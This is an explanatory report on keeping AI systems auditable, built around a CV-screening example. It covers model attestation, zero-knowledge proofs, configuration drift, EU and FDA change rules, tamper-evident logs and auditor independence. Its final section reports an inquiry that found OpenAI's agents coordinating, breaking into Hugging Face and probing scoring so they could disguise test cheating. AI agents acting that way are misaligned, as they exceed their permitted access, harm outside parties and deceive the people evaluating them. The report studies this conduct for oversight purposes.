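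A fingerprint of the weights also covers only part of the CV system. The company could keep the audited model but change its written instructions so that the model marks down career gaps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed statement that covers the instructions as well as the model, the input and the output. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would add the software that runs the model, the settings for randomness and the filters. *KNOX* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint each model in a system that uses several in turn, so that nobody can quietly replace the model that checks the others.

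Some parts of a system are harder to cover. The CV system looks up qualifications in a database, and if that database is on another computer, the signed statement doesn't show that the database's contents are the ones the auditor saw. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) finds that the evidence on secure AI chips is mainly about keeping data private while a model runs, with less on whether calls to outside tools are genuine. The chips also depend on a trustworthy main processor.

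Schnabl and colleagues would let a company audit a compressed version of a model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from the full one. But that statement wouldn't prove that the two behave alike. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and a more precise version answered 58.9%, though the more precise version also had room for longer inputs. If the two versions can differ that much in accuracy, they might also differ in fairness, so the auditor should test the version that customers will use.

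Volkswagen's cars could have passed a check of this kind, because the cheating software was in every car. Similarly, if the CV system contained code that recognised an auditor's account, attestation would show the same code before and after the audit, so somebody would still have to read the code to find the problem.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a commitment to the audited weights, a short string that ties it to those weights without revealing them. When the system scores a CV, the company produces a proof that the committed model gives that score for that CV. An examiner can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights.

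To build a proof, software turns the model's calculation into an enormous set of equations. The examiner cannot check them all, so the proof uses random challenges that a cheating company is almost certain to fail. One common method, called sumcheck, checks the long sums that make up most of the calculation. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round, the company must answer a random challenge consistently with its earlier answers. If the original total was false, its answers will almost certainly become inconsistent.

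The proof must also use the weights the company committed to. Otherwise, a company could run a cheaper model, produce a valid proof of that calculation, and attach it to the audited model's commitment. *VRMaaS* (2026) prevents this with two linked checks, one showing that certain values belong to the registered weights and the other that the calculation used those same values.

The main drawback is the amount of computing the company needs to produce each proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the computing requirements reported for recent systems. The figures are based on different hardware and levels of security, so they are only a rough guide.

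| System | What it proves | Largest model, in parameters | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | The model processed one text of 2,048 tokens correctly | 13 billion | About 13 minutes per text on one A100 chip |
| DeepProve | The model generated a whole reply | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute on ordinary processors |
| Attestable, a commercial system | The model produced the output | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
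| VeriLoRA | The company carried out one step of additional training correctly | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |

Attestable's result suggests that the time needed per token is falling quickly. Attestable is about 20 times as fast as zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size, though it also uses a newer chip. The largest commercial models are still many times bigger than any in the table.

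At zkLLM's speed, proving the scores of a million applications a year would keep about 25 chips constantly busy. The company could instead record a commitment to each CV and its score on the day of scoring, and later prove only the scores that the auditor picks at random. If a substitute had handled 10% of the applications, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. One chip could produce those 30 proofs in less than seven hours. This seems the most practical use of the method for now, provided that the company cannot alter its records after learning which applications the auditor has chosen.

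An auditor could also use zero-knowledge proofs to examine a model that she cannot see. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a company commits to its model's weights once, then proves that the committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs that the auditor picks. The company can reuse the commitment in later audits. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for the covered operations on one 512-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model. But they measured the operations separately on artificial data and added up the times, so a complete audit might take longer.

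Even a valid proof may describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert a model's numbers into a simpler format before proving anything. If the live service uses the original format, its scores may occasionally differ from those in the proof. The company should therefore run the simpler version for customers too, and the auditor should test that version.

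### What designers must build in

Most companies cannot yet attest or prove every answer, but they can make a swap easier to detect and prepare for the stronger methods. For the CV company, this would mean:

- Giving each release one fingerprint that covers the weights, instructions, filter, settings, software and qualifications database. The audit report should print it, and the system should return it with every score. A fingerprint that the company reports about itself doesn't prove anything, but it catches honest mistakes and gives secure hardware something to confirm later.
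- Letting the auditor collect reference answers during the audit. She might run 20 borderline applications 1,000 times each and keep them secret from the company.
- Letting auditors test through ordinary customer accounts. An audit needs a special interface for deeper tests, but the auditor should repeat some of them where the company cannot recognise her. The contract should allow this in advance, so that the company can't treat it as a breach of its terms.
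- Recording each input, output and release fingerprint, along with the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare overall frequencies from checks that use the same seed. With the seed, an auditor who has the audited model can re-run a particular applicant's score and see whether it comes out the same, apart from small differences between computers.
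- Asking the model's supplier to name the exact version and numerical precision in the contract, and to offer attestation when it can. If the company buys through a reseller, it should also run its own signature test.
- Keeping code that identifies customers away from code that scores applications. An auditor can then confirm fairly quickly that the scoring code has no way of knowing who sent a CV.

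## Keeping a system checkable after release

A release fingerprint can show that an employer is running the version the auditor tested. But if the system gets monthly updates, the fingerprint will stop matching within weeks, and someone will then have to decide how much of the audit still applies.

Certifiers have traditionally examined a product, issued a certificate for a fixed period, and examined the product again before renewing it. Kim and colleagues want evaluation to continue throughout a system's life instead, partly because faults are usually cheaper to fix when found early. Brundage and colleagues also favour continuous checking, because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

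Developers have the opposite worry, that every update will put a system's approval back under review. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns that a broad reading of the European rules could discourage companies from improving their systems. That could make systems less safe, because a delayed update may be one that fixes a fault.

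### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a running system from its approved set-up. An AI system can drift even when its model's weights stay the same, because other parts of the system control what text the model receives and what happens to its answer.

| What changes | Example in the CV system | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The company adds "prefer recent experience" | Parents returning from leave drop down the ranking |
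| Filter | The filter misses photographs in a new file format | The model sees applicants' faces |
| Tool | The qualifications database loses a list of foreign universities | Polish degrees count as missing |
| Routing | Applications sent in the evening go to a cheaper model | People who apply after work get less accurate scores |
| Customer settings | A recruiter raises the shortlist cut-off | The gap between men and women changes |

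In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation.

Routing caused a less obvious problem at Anthropic that summer. From 5 August, a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August made the fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic later admitted that its tests had not detected the drop in quality that users were reporting.

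Customers can also cause drift. In an example from CERRE, a personnel department adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's interface, which may change the system's risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data.

Drift can also come from a change in a connected system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. If the first system's vendor recalibrates its model, the alarms may become less reliable even though the second system is unchanged.

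### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its validity conditions fails. This requires conditions that people or software can check with little effort. A condition such as "The system remains fair" would be useless, because checking it means repeating the audit.

For the CV system, an auditor might write:

| Finding | Valid while | If the condition fails |
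|---|---|---|
| The shortlisting gap between men and women is below 5 points | The model, instructions and filter match their audited fingerprints, and the cut-off is between 60 and 75 | Repeat the fairness test |
| The system recognises foreign degrees | The database has lost no entries | Repeat the degree test |
| Scores are accurate for office jobs | At least 90% of applications are for office jobs | Warn employers, and test the other jobs |
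| Staff review each release carefully | The same team follows the same procedure | Interview the new team |

Setting separate conditions for each finding partly addresses the developers' worry, since after a change to the database the company has to repeat only one test and the other findings remain valid. The auditor should base the limits on evidence, for instance by testing the system at several cut-offs between 60 and 75. If the limits are too tight, findings will lapse every month and employers will learn to ignore the warnings.

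Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the system for configuration drift and changes in behaviour.

The CV company could have a yearly visit from the auditor, a fairness test whenever it replaces the model, and a nightly run of 300 fixed test CVs. If a change altered the decision on 1% of CVs like these, the nightly run would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected CV. But the run would not detect a change in the applicants, such as a sudden rise in warehouse applications.

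### When an update needs a new assessment in Europe

According to the European Commission, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using it. A substantial modification, as defined earlier, is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

The wording is less clear for borderline cases. *Recital 128*, part of the preamble on the European Commission's site, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, a lower threshold, and gives a new operating system as an example. It also exempts changes in systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance. A monthly update by the CV company's engineers is not automatic learning, so the company would have to rely on the general exception for planned changes.

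CERRE considers which changes to a retailer's CV-screening system would count as substantial modifications. It thinks that using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis, probably would. It is unsure about retraining on the past year's applications, changing the scoring weights, extending the system to all the retailer's jobs or replacing the underlying model. These are common updates, and CERRE wants the EU's AI Office to publish worked examples of changes that count as substantial modifications and changes that don't.

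A new assessment may burden developers less than they fear. CERRE points out that the EU's general guide to product rules does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. The CV company also assesses itself, so it would not have to wait for a notified body. Makers of medical devices may have to wait for one, so the worry is better founded for them.

A more serious problem is that small changes can add up. Suppose each monthly update widens the gap between men and women by 0.4 points, and the company investigates only increases of more than half a point. After a year, the gap has grown by 4.8 points without any investigation. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but adds that this would increase the compliance burden. A less burdensome safeguard is for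 the company to compare every release with the version it originally assessed, as well as with the previous month's.

### Logs and monitoring under the Act

From 2 December 2027, systems such as CV screening must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page lists the logs' purposes, which include identifying risks and substantial modifications and supporting post-market monitoring. The law specifies minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification, so the CV-screening company must decide which events are relevant.

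The Act requires the provider to have a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a product's behaviour after release. The European Union dropped a proposed compulsory template for the plan in July 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies that wait for the guidance will have three months to prepare.

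Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the CV system could therefore count. According to the appliedAI Institute, an employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

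CERRE finds no direct duty for customers to tell the original provider when they modify a system. A retailer could start using the CV system for promotions, and the vendor, without knowing this, might keep monitoring it as a tool for outside applicants.

### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different way of handling updates to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device (Ropes & Gray, 2024). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes the plan as a substitute for authorising each significant change separately.

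The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and a further version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, an assessment of their impact, and the method for developing, validating and introducing them.

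For example, a company that makes software for finding lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Its method could require testing the retrained software on 2,000 scans it has never processed, and not releasing it if it finds fewer than 92% of the tumours. The impact assessment might list the risk that retraining makes the software worse on images from older scanners, and the company would test those separately.

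| | EU AI Act, for CV screening | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the plan | The provider | The FDA, before sale |
| What the plan covers | Changes the provider foresaw or planned in its initial assessment | Specific changes, with a test method for them |
| Change outside the plan | New self-assessment, if the change affects compliance or purpose | Possibly a new application to the FDA |
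| Main weakness | The provider can describe its plans very broadly | The FDA approves the method but does not normally check each result before release |

Both systems let a company plan for changes, but in the American one an outsider decides whether the plan is good enough, which matters more than the differences in wording. CERRE acknowledges that European providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A CV company that assesses itself has a strong incentive to define it broadly.

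### One monthly update under both systems

Suppose the CV company's April update replaces the language model with the supplier's newer version and rewords one instruction.

Under the EU rules, the company first checks whether it planned for newer versions of the model in its initial assessment and set limits on their performance. If it did, an update within those limits should not count as a substantial modification. If it did not, it has to ask whether the update affects compliance. Better average accuracy would not show that the system still complies, because the new model could still be less fair to women. In that case, the company might have to repeat the affected parts of its assessment and sign a new declaration. The reworded instruction would probably count as maintenance, although even a short edit such as "prefer recent experience" could do more harm than the new model.

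The FDA does not regulate hiring software, but an auditor could use the same method. At the first audit, she and the company might agree on this plan:

- *Permitted changes.* The company may install newer versions of the model from the same supplier and reword instructions without adding new criteria for ranking applicants.
- *Tests.* Before each release, the company runs 4,800 applications from men and 4,800 from women. The measured shortlisting gap must be no more than 3 points, so that the true gap is probably below 5 after allowing for a 2-point margin of error. The company also tests pairs of CVs with and without a career gap.
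- *Expected impact.* A new model may interpret career gaps differently. The company therefore releases it to 5% of employers for a week and keeps the old version ready.

If the April version has a measured gap of 2.4 points and passes the other tests, the company can begin the release that day without asking the auditor. If the gap is 3.6 points, it has to fix the problem or ask for a new examination. Video analysis in May would need a new examination whatever the results, because the plan does not cover it.

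This seems the best compromise between the two camps. The company can keep its monthly schedule, and an outsider has chosen the test that each update must pass. The auditor would still need reliable records of every update and would have to repeat the test on a few past ones.

### A log that exposes tampering

An ordinary log is a file that an administrator can edit. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before:

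1. When something happens, such as a new release or a change of settings, the system writes a numbered entry with the time and details.
2. The system calculates a fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous entry's fingerprint, and stores both fingerprints with the entry.
3. Every hour, the system sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor or another outsider.
4. During an examination, the auditor recalculates the whole chain and compares it with the fingerprints she already holds.

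In a toy version, the log records the shortlist cut-off each day. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the cut-off and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from 00.

| Entry | Cut-off | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 00 | 0 × 7 + 60 = 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 × 7 + 60 = 480 | 80 |
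| 3 | 75 | 80 | 80 × 7 + 75 = 635 | 35 |
| 4 | 60 | 35 | 35 × 7 + 60 = 305 | 05 |

On the third day, somebody raised the cut-off to 75, and the system rejected many people it would normally have shortlisted. To hide this, an administrator later changes entry 3 to 60. Its fingerprint should now be 20 (80 × 7 + 60 = 620), but entry 4 still lists the previous fingerprint as 35, so the change is detectable. If the administrator also rewrites entry 4, the chain ends in 00 (20 × 7 + 60 = 200). The auditor received 05 on the fourth day, so she knows that somebody has rewritten the log.

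A forger could easily find a false entry that matches a two-digit fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same one.

The outside copy is essential because a company that holds the only copy of the chain can recalculate all of it. Entries are also unprotected until the next fingerprint goes out, so an hourly schedule leaves up to an hour in which somebody could change them unnoticed.

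The chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. This matters because the outside inquiry into OpenAI's July 2026 incident found falsified records. The CV company can make entries harder to falsify by having separate parts of the system keep their own counts. If the web form received 1,000 applications and the scoring log lists 940, someone has to explain the other 60. Attestation of the running model would also help, because the hardware, rather than the company, would sign the model's identity.

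### Who may read the log, and for how long

A complete log of CV screening would contain a lot of personal information, so different readers should see different parts. An applicant could see the entries about her own application, including the version that scored it and whether a person reviewed the result. An employer could see its own vacancies and settings. The auditor would need every entry, but without names, and could read a sample of the full CVs at the company's offices. A regulator could see whatever the law lets it demand. The log should also record each time anyone, including the company's own engineers, opens a CV.

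The Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to data protection law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page shows. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for deployers. An auditor who visits once a year might therefore find half the year's logs gone, and a rejected applicant who learns of a problem eight months later might find no record of how the system scored her.

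Keeping everything for longer would be bad for privacy, but the company can separate the chain from the personal data. It stores each CV in an encrypted file and puts only the CV's fingerprint in the log, so it can delete the CV without breaking the chain. It should mix a secret random number into each fingerprint and delete that number with the CV. Otherwise, somebody with a copy of an old CV could calculate its fingerprint and confirm that the person had applied. The company could then delete the CVs after a year, say, and keep the record of releases, settings and tests for much longer.

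Checks for racial bias are harder because the law gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, health and religion. Under the July amendments, a provider may use such data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also keep other parties from accessing the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The restriction on access appears to prevent an outside auditor from handling the data. She could instead write the test and have the company run it on its own computers, provided she can confirm which program ran. The company should keep the test's totals, since next year's auditor cannot repeat the test once the data are deleted.

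Anthropic said that privacy limits on engineers' access to users' conversations had made its 2025 faults harder to identify and reproduce. A company can reduce this difficulty by asking users who report a problem for permission to examine their case.

### How long a problem takes to notice

Suppose the CV system wrongly rejects or shortlists 2% of applicants, and an update raises this to 3%. Recruiters check a random sample of decisions each week. The formula for detecting a swapped model, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of noticing, gives the number of cases they need:

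(1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / 0.01² ≈ 1,750

At 250 cases a week, this takes seven weeks. The company would expect 35 errors in 1,750 cases at the old rate and about 52 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 47. If the system processes a million applications a year, it would make about 1,350 extra errors in those seven weeks.

By then, the company would also have released at least one more update, so the sample would mix decisions from different versions. To finish within four weeks, recruiters would have to check about 440 cases a week. They would notice a larger fault sooner, since detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take only about 480 cases, or less than two weeks at 250 a week.

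The same rise would take longer to notice in a small group. If a tenth of the sampled cases come from Polish applicants, recruiters check 25 such cases a week and would need 70 weeks to notice the rise. The company should therefore check a larger share of applications from groups it has reason to worry about.

The sample must include rejected applicants, because an employer soon notices a bad candidate on the shortlist but never meets a good one who was left off. Recruiters should also judge each CV before seeing the system's score, or they may simply agree with it.

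### What monitoring has found

Monitoring after release has sometimes contradicted developers' claims about their products. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan used the records of 27,697 patients to test Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the software widely, though the FDA had not reviewed it. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The software missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays.

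Approved devices also develop problems. Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The other 890 may be sound, or they may have faults that nobody has looked closely enough to find.

Evidence about approved devices is often missing. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices and found that only 9.0% included a prospective study for monitoring the device after sale, and 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Some manufacturers may have collected more than they published, but a hospital choosing a device could not have known that.

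Regulators of driverless cars receive crash reports, which are useful only if they are complete. In October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first report to the federal safety agency left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report. The car had recorded what happened, but the federal agency relied on the company's summary.

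Outsiders with their own records can also check whether an update has worked. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing stopped buses. Waymo changed its software, but the school district reported five more cases after the update. Waymo then issued a recall to correct the software. CV screening has no equivalent independent record, so employers and applicants need to keep their own records to compare with the vendor's.

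### Design requirements

For the CV company, and for most vendors of similar systems, staying checkable after release would require:

- A complete list of the parts and settings that can change the system's behaviour, including those that customers control. Software should compare the running system with the audited list at least hourly.
- A public page showing which audit findings still hold, which have lapsed and why. It should update automatically when a validity condition fails.
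- A change plan that an outside examiner has approved, with the permitted changes, the test for each and the result that would stop a release.
- A comparison of every release with the originally audited version, and a way to restore the previous release within an hour.
- A tamper-evident log of releases, settings, tests and decisions, with fingerprints going to an outsider every hour.
- Separate storage for personal data, so that the company can delete a CV without breaking the log.
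- A weekly random check of accepted and rejected applicants, large enough to detect a rise in errors before the next update.
- An alert to the vendor when a customer changes an important setting or starts using the system for a new purpose.
- A complaints form that gives applicants a copy of their submission and sends the complaint to the auditor as well as the company.

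## Whether an examiner paid by the company can be independent

Under the usual arrangement, the CV company pays the auditor who approves its change plan and holds the fingerprints of its log. It also chooses her, agrees what she will examine and decides who else reads the report.

Each of these powers gives the company a way to get a more favorable result. It can ask three firms how they would test the system and hire the one with the least demanding plan. It can imply to the auditor that next year's contract depends on this year's conclusion. It can narrow the audit's scope, and if the report is still bad, it can withhold the report and hire another firm. The companies that signed the White House accord will also choose their own auditors.

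### The case for letting the company pay

Defenders of this arrangement point out that somebody has to pay, and that the company has the money and gains from a good report. They argue that other pressures keep the auditor honest. If buyers stop believing her reports, no company will want one, so an auditor with fifty clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one. People who relied on a negligent report may also be able to sue her.

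Professional rules add a further check. Desai argues that the assurance profession has spent decades setting standards for competence, independence and quality control in finance, security and privacy. She would be wary of a favourable report from a firm that had helped design the controls it examined. Companies have also paid their own financial auditors for generations, and investors still find the accounts useful.

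Some of these advocates, including Desai, sell audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules, to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would benefit from rules they already meet, but people who sell audits are also well placed to know how their competitors cut corners.

The fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows that a bad audit can ruin an auditor, but also that this threat doesn't guarantee a good audit. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. When Enron's fraud came out, Andersen lost its clients and collapsed within a year. The whole firm shared the reputation, but the partners in charge of Enron had one very large client to keep happy. Andersen's reputation suffered only because Enron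 went bankrupt in public, and biased hiring software seldom fails so visibly.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these pressures are enough comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly emissions audit to the state's pollution board, and they hire and pay the auditor themselves. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

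In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

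1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated some of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of such a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

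Near the end of the experiment, the same agencies took measurements at a random sample of the other plants. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes under both arrangements.

| Arrangement | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
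| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old arrangement, many false readings were just below the limit. About 37% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 10% of the back-check readings. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. Since the auditors were the same, the improvement came from the arrangement. This is also evidence against a theory from the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

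The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserves its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution from the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. The researchers doubt that paying auditors centrally would work on its own, because plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

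Gujarat's pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the officials can influence the assignments.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat certified its auditors, required rotation and could bar auditors from working, yet they still filed false reports on a large scale. Several proposals for AI include roughly these safeguards and no more. A low audit price is a warning sign for AI too. If vendors of hiring software can buy a "bias audit" for less than it costs to run the tests, the auditor is probably not running them.

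Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Back-checks would suit some AI audits even better than they suited pollution audits. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings. With a frozen copy of the CV system, a second auditor can run the same 9,600 applications and should find almost the same gap between men and women. But back-checks work only when there is something to measure. If an auditor concludes that a frontier developer manages its risks well, a second auditor may disagree without either of them having been careless or dishonest.

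Back-checks also deter an auditor less if she has few clients. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. With a 20% chance of a check at each plant, a team that audited 15 and falsified every report had a 96% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁵). An auditor of frontier developers might have two clients, which would lower the chance to 36%. The overseer should probably check every audit she does.

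The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that punished the worst plants. If nobody acts on an honest report about the CV system, the vendor has much less reason to fix it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

### Breast implants and a certifier's liability

The case of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, shows how well the threat of lawsuits works. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed TÜV as the notified body for its silicone breast implants. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval several times. *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) explains that from October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unauthorised gel and hid it during the certifiers' annual visits. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and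 PIP was in liquidation two weeks later.

The purchasing records could have revealed the fraud years earlier. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. TÜV argued that comparing gel purchases with implant production was complicated, and that it had to do so only if it already had grounds for suspicion. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. The court held that the mismatch was itself an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit.

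TÜV's position had some support in EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It had to do more only when evidence suggested a problem. The court left compensation to national law, and national courts disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that, early on, a French court held TÜV liable and German courts did not. In 2015, the appeal court in Aix found that TÜV was not at fault. In 2021, it ruled the other way, accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000. The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in 2023, but annulled part of the ruling because the appeal court had contradicted itself about dates.

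The French courts faulted TÜV for a lack of vigilance but did not find that it had been lenient with PIP to keep its fees, so the case is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment. It is more useful for judging whether liability deters careless auditing. France's highest court settled the main question 13 years after the fraud came to light, and an auditor deciding how thoroughly to check will not feel much pressure from a judgment that might be that far away.

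EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. An AI auditor can also compare a company's output with its supplier's records, a check that would have caught PIP. If the CV company scored a million applications last year but its model supplier billed it for 600,000, something other than the audited model probably scored the rest. The company should let the auditor get the billing figures directly from the supplier.

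### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated hiring software like the CV company's. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results online. The city's rules disqualify any auditor who helped develop, sell or use the software, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The rules still let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor.

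Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law.

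Nearly all the published audits reported that each group compared was selected at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software was fair or whether employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right office.

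Few of the audit reports produced under Local Law 144 are public, so they provide little evidence about whether paid auditors falsify results. The law does show that a rule on auditors' independence achieves little if the company can decide that it doesn't need an audit. The city could fix this cheaply by making employers register all their hiring software and give a reason for any they consider exempt. An inspector could then check a random sample of the exemptions.

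### The inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

The most revealing AI case is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had no legal duty to allow the inquiry. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains that the incident did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

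Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in unusual detail.

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026, as defined by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, of which OpenAI added one |
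| Evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, a copy of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Missing access | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything non-public, and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

Wijk and colleagues still found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They also showed that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could disguise the cheating. This corrected a common misunderstanding. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that media accounts had often described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test.

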